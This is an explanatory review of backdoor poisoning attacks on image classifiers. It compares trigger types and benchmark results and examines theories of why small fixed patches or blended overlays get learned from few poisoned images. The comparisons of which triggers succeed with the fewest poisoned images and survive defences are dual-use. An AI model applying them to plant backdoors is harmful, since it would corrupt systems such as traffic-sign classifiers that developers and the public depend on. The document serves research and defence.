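# Why some backdoor attacks on image classifiers work better than others: trigger structure and learned features

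## What a backdoor attack is and how attacks are compared

A backdoor attack on an image classifier leaves the trained model working normally on ordinary images, but makes it give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most of these attacks work by data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered images to the training set. Published attacks differ greatly in how many altered images they need (from a few dozen to a few thousand), how easily a person can spot the trigger, and how reliably it works. Researchers have proposed explanations for these differences based on the shape of the trigger and what a neural network learns from its training images.

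The usual example is a traffic sign classifier trained on photographs from the web. An attacker takes a few hundred photographs of stop signs, adds a yellow sticky note to each sign, labels them all "speed limit" and gets them into the training set. The sticky note appears in all of these photographs and no others, so the network learns to treat it as strong evidence for "speed limit", often well before it can tell the signs themselves apart. The model still classifies a bare stop sign correctly, and the developer's test scores look fine because none of the test photographs has a sticky note. But anyone who puts a note on a real stop sign can now make the model classify it as a speed limit sign. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, take this example from the work that introduced the attack and point out that the big crowdsourced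 datasets are too large for anyone to check in full.

### The terms

The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images, here "speed limit". The sticky-note attack is a dirty-label attack because it adds the trigger and changes the label to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, for example by adding sticky notes to speed-limit signs, and leaves their correct labels in place. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, but someone inspecting the dataset won't find any mislabelled images.

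The poison fraction, π, is the share of training images that carry the trigger. Its value depends on whether it is measured against the whole training set or a single class. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of its ten classes. An attacker who alters 250 images from one class has poisoned 0.5% of the whole set but 5% of that class.

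The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. For example, CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images that do not show a cat. If cat is the target class and the model classifies 8,100 of these images as cats when the trigger is added, the ASR is 90%. Some papers seem to compute the ASR differently. For failed attacks on ten-class datasets, some report an ASR of about 10% and others about 1%. The papers that report 10% probably include the target class's own images, which count as successes even if the backdoor has no effect. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger.

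Several of the theories are geometrical, and for those an image is just a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An additive trigger moves every image the same way through this space:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the clean image and v is the trigger direction, a vector of length 1. The trigger strength α is the distance that the image moves. For example, doubling the strength of a reddish tint doubles α but does not change v. The attacker can use different strengths in training and at test time, so training strength and test strength are separate quantities.

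The covariance of two pixels measures how much they rise and fall together across a dataset. Two neighbouring pixels of sky have a large covariance, since both are bright by day and dark at night. The covariance matrix Σ contains these values for every pair of pixels. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction u that the matrix scales without rotating (Σu = λu), and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the images along u. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness, so brightness lies close to an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. A fine checkerboard lies close to a low-variance direction, one with a small eigenvalue, because photographs differ little in how much of that pattern they contain. For any trigger direction v, the variance of clean images along it is vᵀΣv, which can be used to measure how unusual a trigger is relative to the data without human inspection.

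Other theories concern what happens inside the network. A feature is a pattern in the input that the model uses to decide the class, such as the octagonal outline of a stop sign. A representation is the vector of activations that an inner layer computes for an image. Two photographs of the same sign from different angles can have similar representations even though few of their pixels match. In the lazy regime, training leaves the features almost fixed and changes only their weighting. This is roughly what happens when a developer takes a network trained to recognise animals, freezes all but the last layer and trains that layer on road signs. In the feature-learning regime, the features adapt to the data, and the network can learn a new feature, such as one that detects yellow squares.

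### The attacks that recur

BadNets, the original attack, overwrites a small block of pixels with a fixed patch. Blended faintly mixes a whole second picture into the image. SIG adds sinusoidal stripes, which are regular waves of brightness across the picture, but only to images of the target class. The label-consistent attack also changes only target-class images. It distorts them slightly to make their real content harder for the network to use, then adds a patch.

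ISSBA, which many papers call SSBA, uses a neural network to hide a string of text in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image. WaNet applies the same slight warp to each image instead of adding anything to it. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that computes a faint pattern a network already treats as strong evidence of the target class. Composite attacks use ordinary content as the trigger, such as two familiar objects in the same picture.

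*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by trigger type, labelling strategy and the stage at which the attacker steps in. Differences in stage make results hard to compare, because some attackers can only alter data while others also control training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs 20 attacks and 32 defences in common code, puts BadNets, Blended, SIG, ISSBA and the label-consistent attack in the data-only group and WaNet in the group that controls training. WaNet is in the second group because of its training recipe, which *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes. In that recipe, 10% of the images carry the warp and the target label, while another 20% carry the warp plus random noise and keep their correct labels, so the network learns to respond to the exact warp and ignore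 similar ones.

*TrojanZoo*, another benchmark (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), measured how much control over training affects ASR. With triggered images mixed into the dataset at random, the BadNets patch had an ASR of 59.3%. With the same trigger, ASR rose to 72.4% when each training batch contained triggered images alongside the clean versions of the same images. Input-model co-optimisation (IMC), an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, reached 100% on CIFAR-10, where the plain patch had 72.4%. We can't credit IMC's trigger with the whole difference, because IMC also optimises the model. The same caution applies to any table that lists WaNet beside BadNets without noting what access each attacker had, since a comparison tests a theory about triggers only when both attackers had the same access.

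### What it means for one attack to beat another

Papers most often claim that an attack is better because it achieves a higher attack success rate (ASR) with the same fraction of poisoned images or, almost equivalently, the same ASR with fewer poisoned images. An attack can also be better because it is harder to see, reduces clean accuracy less, or still works after the model's owner modifies the model. An attack that is better on one of these measures may well be worse on another.

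Visibility is the hardest of these to define. Wu and colleagues class the BadNets patch as visible and SIG's stripes as invisible, which may be fair for a person glancing at the picture, but the stripes make the longer change to the image. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings as a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels for BadNets and stripes with an amplitude of 40, on a brightness scale that runs to 255, for SIG. The patch changes 27 colour values, so even on a pure black corner it moves the image by no more than 255 × √27, or about 1,325. The stripes change nearly all 3,072 values by an average (root mean square) of 40/√2, which moves the image by about 1,570 if one ignores clipping at black and white. The "invisible" trigger is therefore the stronger one in the sense of α. Comparing attacks at equal visibility can easily give a different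 winner from comparing them at equal length.

Clean accuracy usually reveals little about a backdoor attack because it barely drops. Abad and colleagues found drops of less than one percentage point in almost all their settings, and about two points for one large network on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Clean-label attacks can lower it much more when the poison fraction is high. In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles) on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. Its clean accuracy was 96.6% without any attack and 96.5% under Blended, but only 87.0% under SIG and 86.9% under the label-consistent attack. This is probably because a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 has to alter all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then never sees an unaltered example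 of that class, and it loses roughly the tenth of its accuracy that the class accounts for. The drop under SIG is therefore poor evidence against its striped trigger, since 10% of the whole set is too much to poison in a clean-label attack.

The ranking of attacks changes most when they are compared by how well the backdoor survives later changes to the model. Pang and colleagues retrained all the layers of backdoored models on clean data, as a developer might when adapting a model to a new task. The attack success rate (ASR) of the plain patch fell from 72.4% to 30.4%. TrojanNN, which optimises its trigger to excite neurons that clean images rarely use, fell from 91.5% to 27.1%, below the plain patch. IMC still had an ASR of 88.7%. But when they moved models from ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10, the plain patch kept an ASR of 77.0% and IMC dropped to 14.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that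 the stronger attacks overfit to the data on which the attacker tuned them. This is plausible and fits the general pattern in their results, in which attacks with a lower ASR on the original data often transferred better.

### What the side-by-side tests found

The 2022 BackdoorBench supplement gives the clearest numbers by poison fraction. Wu and colleagues trained a mid-sized residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers, on CIFAR-10. The BadNets trigger was the 3 × 3 white patch, and the Blended trigger was a Hello Kitty picture at 20% weight. Both attacks alter only the data, including the labels, so the comparison is fair in terms of the attacker's access.

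| Share of the whole training set | Poisoned images | ASR of BadNets | ASR of Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The attacks differ little at a poison fraction of 10%, but they differ greatly at 0.1%, where fifty images are enough for the overlay to work more often than not, while the patch has effectively failed. ISSBA did no better than the patch at low poison fractions, with a success rate of 1.6% at 0.1% and 35.7% at 0.5%. Its trigger covers the whole image, like Blended's, so coverage alone cannot explain why Blended is strong. The obvious difference is that Blended adds the same picture every time and ISSBA does not.

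Blended also beats the patch on other models and datasets. On the vision transformer, at 10% poisoning, it scored 99.7% to the patch's 94.1%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Wu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training set and measured 98.6% for Blended and 75.9% for BadNets. The BadNets figure is far above the 1.2% in the table's first row, which may be because 0.1% of ImageNet is nearly 1,300 images. On CIFAR-10, that many images would fall between the rows for 1% and 5%, where the patch scored between 75% and 89%. This is only one data point, and the larger images may have had a larger patch, but it suggests that the number of poisoned images may be a better basis for comparing results across datasets than the poison fraction, which nearly everyone reports.

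Even on the same dataset, attacks that use similar numbers of poisoned images can have very different success rates. Koffas and colleagues also put patches on CIFAR-10 images and changed the labels, and they report an ASR of 100% from 300 poisoned images upward, which is 0.6% of the training set. Wu and colleagues got 50% from 250. Koffas and colleagues used different patches, which were squares of random colours at least 4 pixels wide, and a different pair of small networks. Both attacks are called BadNets in the literature, yet their results differ by about as much as those of BadNets and Blended in the table.

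#### Size, position and colour

Abad and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the patch's size, position and colour. They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models on three datasets, using four network architectures and poisoning between 0.5% and 2% of the whole training set. The patches had sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's and came in five positions and three colours. They started from pretrained networks and froze nearly all the layers, so their setup is close to the lazy regime.

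Patch size had the largest effect. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned, widening a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image's side raised the ASR of one network from 40% to more than 90%. With a large patch, the poison fraction hardly mattered. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, found that size had little effect on most attacks, which gained less than ten percentage points as the patch grew from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels. Transparency weakened the attacks more. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an opaque 3 × 3 patch had an ASR of 90.0%, while a 7 × 7 patch at a transparency of 0.8 was almost ineffective, with an ASR of 11.4%.

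The two results are probably compatible. In the 2022 BackdoorBench supplement, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no layers frozen, the attack success rate was 64.6% for a single white pixel, 90.2% for a 2 × 2 patch, 95.0% for a 3 × 3 patch and 97.9% for a 5 × 5 patch. Most of the gain came from the first increase in size. Trigger size matters a lot when an attack is close to failing, and frozen layers and small poison fractions keep an attack close to failing. Pang and colleagues, whose attacker controls the training, mostly worked in the range where a larger trigger adds little, and there even a single opaque pixel could reach 99.7% with IMC.

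Abad and colleagues found no trigger position or colour that worked best in general. On CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, small patches did worst in the middle of the image. On Tiny ImageNet they worked only in the middle, and in the corners the ASR was mostly around zero. Abad and colleagues attribute this to where the objects sit in the pictures, which may be right, though they did not test it. A black patch in the corner of a digit image also failed, because the corner was already black. Koffas and colleagues found that position hardly mattered on CIFAR-10. Frozen layers may also explain this difference. A network that can learn its own detector for the patch can detect it anywhere, while one limited to existing features depends on how those features respond at that position.

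On the frozen networks, at a poison fraction of 2%, the best ASR was 99% for the patch, 90% for ISSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, ISSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. WaNet's low ASR is weak evidence about warping as a trigger, because its designers assumed an attacker who controls training, and the attacker here did not. The gap between the patch and ISSBA is more informative, since both attacks require only poisoning the training data. However, that gap reversed on the fully fine-tuned vision transformer at a poison fraction of 10%, where ISSBA reached 97.6% and the patch 94.1%.

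#### Architectures and defences

Studies disagree about which networks are easiest to attack. Abad and colleagues say VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, is the easiest, and attribute this to its large capacity. Pang and colleagues rank VGG as the least vulnerable of three networks. The other two have shortcut connections, which they argue help the trigger's signal pass through the network. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the results varied by attack. BadNets did especially well on VGG, ISSBA and WaNet generally did worse on VGG than on networks with residual connections, and Blended did about equally well on all of them. The studies used different versions of VGG and trained them differently, so they don't cleanly test either explanation. Still, the 2024 result makes a single ranking doubtful, because an architecture's vulnerability seems to depend on the trigger.

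Blended was also the most consistent attack across datasets in the 2022 tests, and BadNets was the least. BadNets' performance dropped on CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs, then recovered on Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues had used a larger patch.

Without a defence, poisoning more images raises the ASR on nearly every architecture tried, but with a defence this can fail. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that against defences that fine-tune the model on a few clean images, the ASR rose with the poison fraction and then dropped sharply. They argue that heavy poisoning makes poisoned and clean images easier to tell apart and makes the model fit the clean ones less closely, so that fine-tuning changes more of its weights. Their example is the label-consistent attack at 5% and 10% of CIFAR-10. At 10% the attacker has poisoned the whole target class, which would loosen the fit by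 itself, so the example may exaggerate the effect. The effect is probably real, though, because the same rise and fall appears with other attacks, including BadNets on some architectures. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended, one of the oldest attacks in the benchmark, was among the hardest to remove.

A smaller experiment in TrojanZoo tests the effect of the trigger's shape more directly. Pang and colleagues kept the trigger at nine pixels but scattered them at random over the image instead of packing them into a 3 × 3 square. The ASR of the plain BadNets attack rose from 72.4% to 97.6%. They attribute the gain to the larger space the attacker has for optimising the trigger when it doesn't have to be a square. That cannot explain the BadNets result, because BadNets doesn't optimise its trigger, and the two attacks in the test that did the most optimising, including IMC, lost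 a few points. Neither the number of pixels nor the number of poisoned images can account for the 25-point difference between the two BadNets triggers.

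## The corner patch: why it is learned before the objects

The most detailed theory of how a network learns a backdoor covers the simplest trigger, a BadNets-style patch in a fixed place. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) compare how long a small network takes to learn the patch with how long it takes to learn the objects in the pictures. They find that the network can learn the patch first, even though few images contain it, because the patch looks the same in each of those images while the evidence for each class is split among many features.

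### The simplified images and network

In their model, an image is a row of P tiles, and each tile is a list of d numbers. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1. One tile holds the evidence for the class. Its content is y·u, where u is one of K equally likely features, u₁ to u_K. The features have the same length and are orthogonal (at right angles), so learning one doesn't help with the others. A second tile holds strong random noise, and the remaining tiles hold weak noise, like a blurry background.

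The attacker takes n_po of the n training images, all from outside the target class, and changes their labels to the target class. In each image, the attacker also overwrites one of the weak-noise tiles with a fixed vector v, so the patch never covers the object. Because v is the whole content of the patch and not a unit vector, its length ‖v‖ serves as the trigger strength α. Li and Liu also assume that v is orthogonal to all K features.

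The network has C filters, w₁ to w_C. Each filter takes its inner product with every tile, passes the result through an activation function φ, and the network adds everything up:

F(x) = Σ_c Σ_p φ(⟨w_c, x_p⟩)

The network predicts class +1 when the total is positive. The function φ(z) equals z³/3 for small inputs and continues as a straight line beyond 1. Training starts from small random weights and changes only the filters, since the second layer only adds.

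### The race

Each training step moves a filter along a weighted sum of the tiles in the training set. A tile gets more weight if the network still misclassifies its image and if the filter already responds to the tile. Li and Liu split this sum into a noise part, a feature part and a trigger part. The noise points in a different random direction in every image, so it adds up to very little. About n/K images push the filter toward each class feature. The poisoned images among these push the wrong way because their labels are false, but this hardly matters when they are few. All n_po poisoned images push the filter toward the trigger, in exactly the same direction.

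Let g be the response ⟨w, v⟩ of the filter that happens to start out most sensitive to the patch. Early in training, with constants dropped,

dg/dt = (n_po/n) · ‖v‖² · g²

The g² comes from the cubic activation. It makes growth feed on itself, so the response stays almost flat for a long time and then shoots up. It starts at about σ₀‖v‖, where σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights, and solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned the trigger:

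T_v ≈ n / (n_po · ‖v‖³ · σ₀)

For a class feature the same calculation applies with n/K images in place of n_po:

T_u ≈ K / (‖u‖³ · σ₀)

Two of the three powers of length come from the growth rate. The third is a head start, because a longer vector gets a larger response from random weights. The trigger clearly wins when T_v is much smaller than T_u, which means

(‖v‖/‖u‖)³ ≫ n/(n_po · K)

The right-hand side is just the number of images that contain a given class feature divided by the number that contain the trigger.

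Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 training images. If the classes have 50 features, each feature appears in 200 images, twice as many as the trigger, so the trigger breaks even with a feature when it is about 1.3 times as long (the cube root of 2). With only 10 features, each appears in 1,000 images, and the trigger has to be about 2.2 times as long to break even. These figures leave out all constants, and the condition requires much more than breaking even. Still, they show that the attack gets easier as the classes get more varied, and that doubling the length of the trigger makes up for an eightfold cut in the number of poisoned images.

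Learning the patch first isn't quite enough for the attack to work, because the network eventually learns the objects too, and a poisoned image contains both the patch and an object from a class other than its label. Li and Liu argue that the false labels keep the response to the patch stronger than the response to the object. If the object response outgrew the patch response, the network would start to misclassify the poisoned training images relative to their false labels, and the corrections would strengthen the patch response and weaken the object response. This part of the argument applies only to dirty-label attacks, because in a clean-label attack the object and the patch indicate the same class and there is no conflict to correct.

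### What the theorem requires

The cubic condition is a heuristic, which Li and Liu reach by setting the noise to zero and ignoring small terms. Their formal theorem has a different condition. With the features scaled to length 1, it requires

n_po · ‖v‖² = ω(n/K)

where ω means that the left side outgrows the right side without limit as the problem gets larger. The length appears squared, not cubed. Since the theorem also assumes that the trigger isn't much shorter than a feature, this is the stricter of the two conditions. Putting the example into it, again without constants, gives break-even ratios of 1.4 and 3.2 instead of 1.3 and 2.2, though strictly speaking one can't evaluate a condition of this kind for a single dataset.

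If the condition holds, with high probability the network reaches a high ASR by about T_v and a high clean accuracy later, by about T_u. A companion theorem shows that the same network, trained on clean data, learns the class features in time of the same order and ignores the patch. So a small amount of poison barely slows the learning of the real task, which fits the tiny drops in clean accuracy in the benchmarks.

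The other assumptions are much harder to satisfy. One is that n·P²·K is far smaller than √d, which makes the noise in different images almost orthogonal and therefore harmless. With 10,000 training images, each tile would need well over 100 million numbers, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. No ordinary image dataset comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, so the theorem proves only that the mechanism can work, and experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

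### Does the network really learn the patch first?

Li and Liu trained an 18-layer residual network to tell CIFAR-10's aeroplanes from its birds, with a BadNets patch on 5% of the whole training set. Over the first five epochs (passes through the training set), the loss, a measure of the network's error, fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The average gradient was also larger for poisoned images, as the theory predicts when every image pushes the network's weights in the same direction. However, the poisoned images also all have the same label, while the clean images are split between two. Gradients from images with opposite labels partly cancel, so some of the gap in gradients would probably appear without any trigger.

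Wu and colleagues measured something similar for Blended on CIFAR-10. At every poison fraction and blending ratio they tried, the gradients of poisoned images were larger than those of clean images and more consistent with one another. When only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, each poisoned image still had a large gradient, but there were too few of them to steer the training, as expected if the push on the trigger is proportional to n_po.

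*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports the faster drop in loss for nine attacks, including BadNets, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. But in some of Wu and colleagues' runs of BadNets, the attack the theory describes, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the backdoor still reached a high ASR. They suspect data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping used to add variety to a dataset. The patch is small and sits in a corner, so a random crop can shift it or cut it off, whereas in the theory it is always intact and in the same tile. This explanation is plausible, partly because the attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* ran without augmentation, although the two studies also used different networks.

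The exception shows that the attack can work even when the network learns the patch after the objects, so learning the patch first can't be the whole reason why the attack works. The exception is consistent with the theorem, which gives only sufficient conditions for the attack to succeed.

Some clean images are also very easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a defence paper, notes that some clean images have as low a loss as the poisoned ones after training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that its defence against BadNets and Blended lowers clean accuracy more when the attacker poisons only 1% of the images, and attributes this to the difficulty of telling a weak backdoor from easily learned clean content. Both observations fit the race if we drop the assumption that all class features are equally long and equally common. A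 few features in a real dataset, such as a plain blue sky, could well be common enough to be learned before the patch.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) builds a defence on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. It measures a feature's strength by how quickly a model's output changes as more training examples contain it. The justification is that if a natural feature were stronger, the attacker could have used it as the trigger for a more effective attack. But attackers don't always choose the best available trigger, and a white square in the corner may be far from the best.

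### A fixed share or a fixed number?

The largest experiment in the paper varies both the size of the training set and the poison fraction. Li and Liu trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for 80 epochs to tell zeros from fives in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They count an attack as successful if the ASR is above 95%. The smallest poison fraction that achieved this was 4% of the whole training set with 4,000 images, 3% with 6,000, and 2% with 8,000 or 10,000. They take this as support for their condition on n_po.

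Converting the percentages into numbers of poisoned images makes the results look rather different. The table gives the ASR for each combination of number and size, with a dash for combinations that weren't tested.

| Poisoned images | Set of 2,000 | Set of 4,000 | Set of 6,000 | Set of 8,000 | Set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.8% | 1.0% | – | 7.0% | – |
| 100 | 0.8% | – | – | – | 79.2% |
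| 120 | 1.1% | 85.8% | 84.3% | – | – |
| 160 | 3.0% | 96.3% | – | 98.9% | – |
| 180 | 11.3% | – | 95.5% | – | – |
| 200 | 69.0% | 99.2% | – | – | 99.3% |

Except in the smallest set, the number of poisoned images predicts success much better than the percentage does. For sets of 4,000 to 8,000 images, the attack first succeeds at 160 to 180 poisoned images. That range is imprecise, because the tests on 6,000 images increased the number poisoned in steps of 60, and when Li and Liu repeated the run with 180 poisoned images, the ASR was 94.1%, just under the threshold for success. The row for 120 poisoned images is better evidence, because making the set 50% larger left the ASR almost unchanged.

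This is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the trigger and the number of class features stay the same, its condition requires n_po to grow in proportion to n, which means a fixed percentage. The required number could grow more slowly if larger datasets contained more distinct features. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the poison requirement as between constant and linear in the size of the training set. But 8,000 zeros and fives are unlikely to contain twice as many kinds of stroke as 4,000 do.

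A more likely explanation is the length of training. The theory measures time in gradient steps, and T_v is proportional to n/n_po. If batches have a fixed size, as is usual, doubling the training set doubles the number of steps per epoch. The size of the set then cancels out when T_v is measured in epochs, so T_v depends only on n_po. With training fixed at 80 epochs, the result would therefore depend on the number of poisoned images, even though the theory is stated in terms of their percentage.

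The timings fit this fairly well. With 160 poisoned images, the ASR rose above 95% and stayed there after 28 epochs on the set of 4,000 and after 25 epochs on the set of 8,000, or after 112,000 and 200,000 images processed. So the backdoor took nearly twice as long to learn when the same poisoned images were mixed into twice as much clean data, and the model trained on the larger set got more training. Separating the two effects would require training on every set for the same number of steps.

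The set of 2,000 doesn't fit this pattern. With 200 poisoned images it reached only 69% after 80 epochs, while the set of 4,000 passed 95% with the same number by epoch 26. Fewer training steps can't directly explain the difference, because training on the smaller set had by the end processed about one and a half times as many images as training on the larger set had by epoch 26, and twice the proportion of them were poisoned. A learning rate that drops after a fixed number of epochs might explain it, since the smallest set would get the fewest steps before the drop, but this is a guess. A set of 2,000 isn't too small for backdoors in general, since a trigger that marks all four corners succeeded there with 120 poisoned images.

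On CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and birds there is no such exception, and the clean images do seem to dilute the poison a little. With 80 poisoned images, the ASR was 98.9% in a set of 2,000, 93.7% in a set of 4,000 and 83.7% in a set of 8,000. With 60, it fell from 82.5% to 41.1% as the set grew from 2,000 to 6,000. The set of 10,000 doesn't fit this pattern, since 100 poisoned images achieved 98.7% there and 94.0% in the set of 2,000. These look like single runs and the results vary erratically, so the safest conclusion is that the number of poisoned images needed grows much more slowly than the dataset, at least when larger datasets also get more training. Other studies have also found near-constant numbers. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), for example, found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well among 50,000 samples and 3 million.

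Clean images can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network that could already read digits. They used 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, and the network classified 9.8% of these as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set and kept the number of training steps the same, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the clean images, the network could link the label 7 to the shapes of the digits as well as to the patch. With them, the shapes alone no longer predicted that label. This probably doesn't explain the failed attacks on the set of 2,000, because Li and Liu tested only on the class they had poisoned. On the digits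 that Clarke and colleagues poisoned, the patch nearly always worked with or without the clean images.

### How much does the length of the trigger matter?

Li and Liu also varied the opacity of the patch, using 6,000 training images. MNIST digits have a black background, so halving the opacity of a corner patch halves its length as a vector. At full opacity, the attack needed 180 to 240 poisoned images to get above 95%. At half opacity it needed 420, and at quarter opacity it had no effect even with 600. Fainter patches also took longer to learn. With 600 poisoned images, the attack succeeded after 13 epochs at full opacity and 25 at half opacity.

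A longer trigger helps, but halving the opacity only roughly doubled the number of poisoned images needed, whereas a cubic law would require about eight times as many. The cube comes from the activation function. Repeating the derivation with φ(z) = z^q/q changes the exponent in the condition to q. Li and Liu took q = 3 from earlier theoretical work and note that their results extend to larger q, but networks used in practice rarely have activations of this kind. Attackers and defenders therefore cannot rely on the eightfold trade-off in the example above.

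### Model complexity and regularisation

Nothing in the race limits how large the weights can get, whereas developers often add a penalty on large weights to stop a model from fitting quirks of its training data. This is a common form of regularisation. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied what it does to backdoors. They trained models to minimise

loss on clean images + β · loss on poisoned images + λ · penalty on the weights

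and raised β from 0, where the poison has no influence, to 1, where it counts in full. A backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on triggered test images against β. If the curve plunges at a small β, the model picks up the backdoor from very little poison. The horizontal axis isn't training time, as it is for Li and Liu, but turning down β has much the same effect as cutting n_po.

Cinà and colleagues mostly used simple models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, which they trained on pairs of classes with 1,500 training images. The input was raw pixels for MNIST and the output of a fixed pretrained network for colour photographs, which puts these tests close to the lazy regime. The curves fell faster with more poison and with larger or more visible triggers, as the race would suggest. They also fell faster with a smaller λ, so strongly regularised models learned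 the backdoor slowly. At some settings, a model had high accuracy on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger.

The reason seems to be that the model must devote some of its weights to the backdoor. Cinà and colleagues tracked the weights of the linear models and saw them grow as β rose, with high values in the corner where the patch was. In a linear model, the weights along the trigger have to be large enough to outweigh the rest of the image, and the smaller the trigger, the larger they must be. A penalty on large weights therefore weakens small triggers most. This is consistent with an earlier proof, cited by Peinemann and colleagues, that for two roughly balanced classes, a model can be backdoored only if it has spare capacity to memorise more than its real task.

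The evidence for deep networks is thinner. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned residual networks of 18 and 50 layers on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, using a pattern over the whole image as the trigger. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoor worked on 42% of test images for the smaller network after 10 epochs and on 53% after 50. For the larger network, the figures were 72% and 81%. With 15% poisoned, the smaller network had already reached 88% after 10 epochs, and training for 50 added only one percentage point. So size and training time mattered mainly when less of the training set was poisoned. But the larger network was also more accurate on clean images, so choosing the less vulnerable network meant giving up some accuracy, which was not the case with the simple models.

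They also propose the slope of the curve at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, as a quick measure of vulnerability. It avoids retraining a simple model for every setting, but it hardly separates the deep networks, which all scored above 0.99 when the slope was measured close to zero. Even when the slope was measured over the whole range of β, the smaller network scored higher at 5% poison and 50 epochs, where the backdoor worked about half the time, than at 15% poison and 10 epochs, where it worked 88% of the time.

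### Where the theory stops

Because the model assumes that the trigger is orthogonal to every class feature, only the trigger's length matters, and two patches of the same length must do equally well. Li and Liu expect that it would be enough to assume the overlap between the trigger and the features is small, but an attacker still couldn't use that to tell which of two low-overlap triggers is better. Length is also an imperfect measure of how well a trigger works outside MNIST. In the model, a pure black patch has length zero, so the network can never learn it. Black patches did fail on handwritten digits in tests by Abad and colleagues, but they succeeded on colour photographs, where black stands out from the background.

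The analysis uses a two-layer network and trains only one layer. A real network has to combine edges, textures and parts over many layers to recognise a bird, while a single early filter can detect a white square. Depth might therefore favour the patch even more than the theory suggests, although the analysis does not show this.

The theory's most serious limitation is that it covers only a trigger that fits inside one tile. Blended, SIG and WaNet change the whole image, including the parts that hold the object. Splitting a patch trigger of fixed total length across several tiles makes each piece shorter, and the cubic activation makes the network much slower to learn short pieces. Scattering a patch should therefore weaken it, but in the test by Pang and colleagues it made the BadNets patch far more effective.

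## Triggers of equal size in different directions

Pang and colleagues' scattered patch had an ASR 25 points higher than their square patch, although both cover the same number of pixels and so change an image by about the same amount. In the notation x′ = x + αv, the two triggers have a similar strength α but different directions v. (The notation fits only roughly, because a patch overwrites pixels instead of adding to them.) Recent theories explain the effect of direction by how much clean images vary along it, and imply that a trigger of a given strength works best in the direction along which clean images vary least.

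Two faint triggers for CIFAR-10 show why this is plausible. One raises every colour value by 4 on the 255-point brightness scale. The other raises half of the values by 4 and lowers the rest by 4, in a fine checkerboard. Both move the image the same distance, 4 × √3,072, or about 222. A slightly brighter photograph of a dog looks like any other photograph of a dog, so labelling it "cat" contradicts the labels of many clean images. Almost no photographs contain a faint checkerboard, so a network can learn to label checkerboards "cat" without getting clean images wrong.

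### Overlap between clean and triggered images

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of this idea in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*. They started from kernel-based models, such as those that predict an image's label by averaging the labels of the training images, with the most weight on the closest ones. New training images hardly change such a model's prediction for a clean image that is far away from them. The adaptability hypothesis is that, in an effective attack on a neural network, the poisoned images likewise have little effect on the predictions for clean images, provided that the two groups are far apart. This distance has to be large relative to the natural spread of clean images. Distance in pixels alone can't explain the difference between the brightness change and the checkerboard, because both move the image equally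 far.

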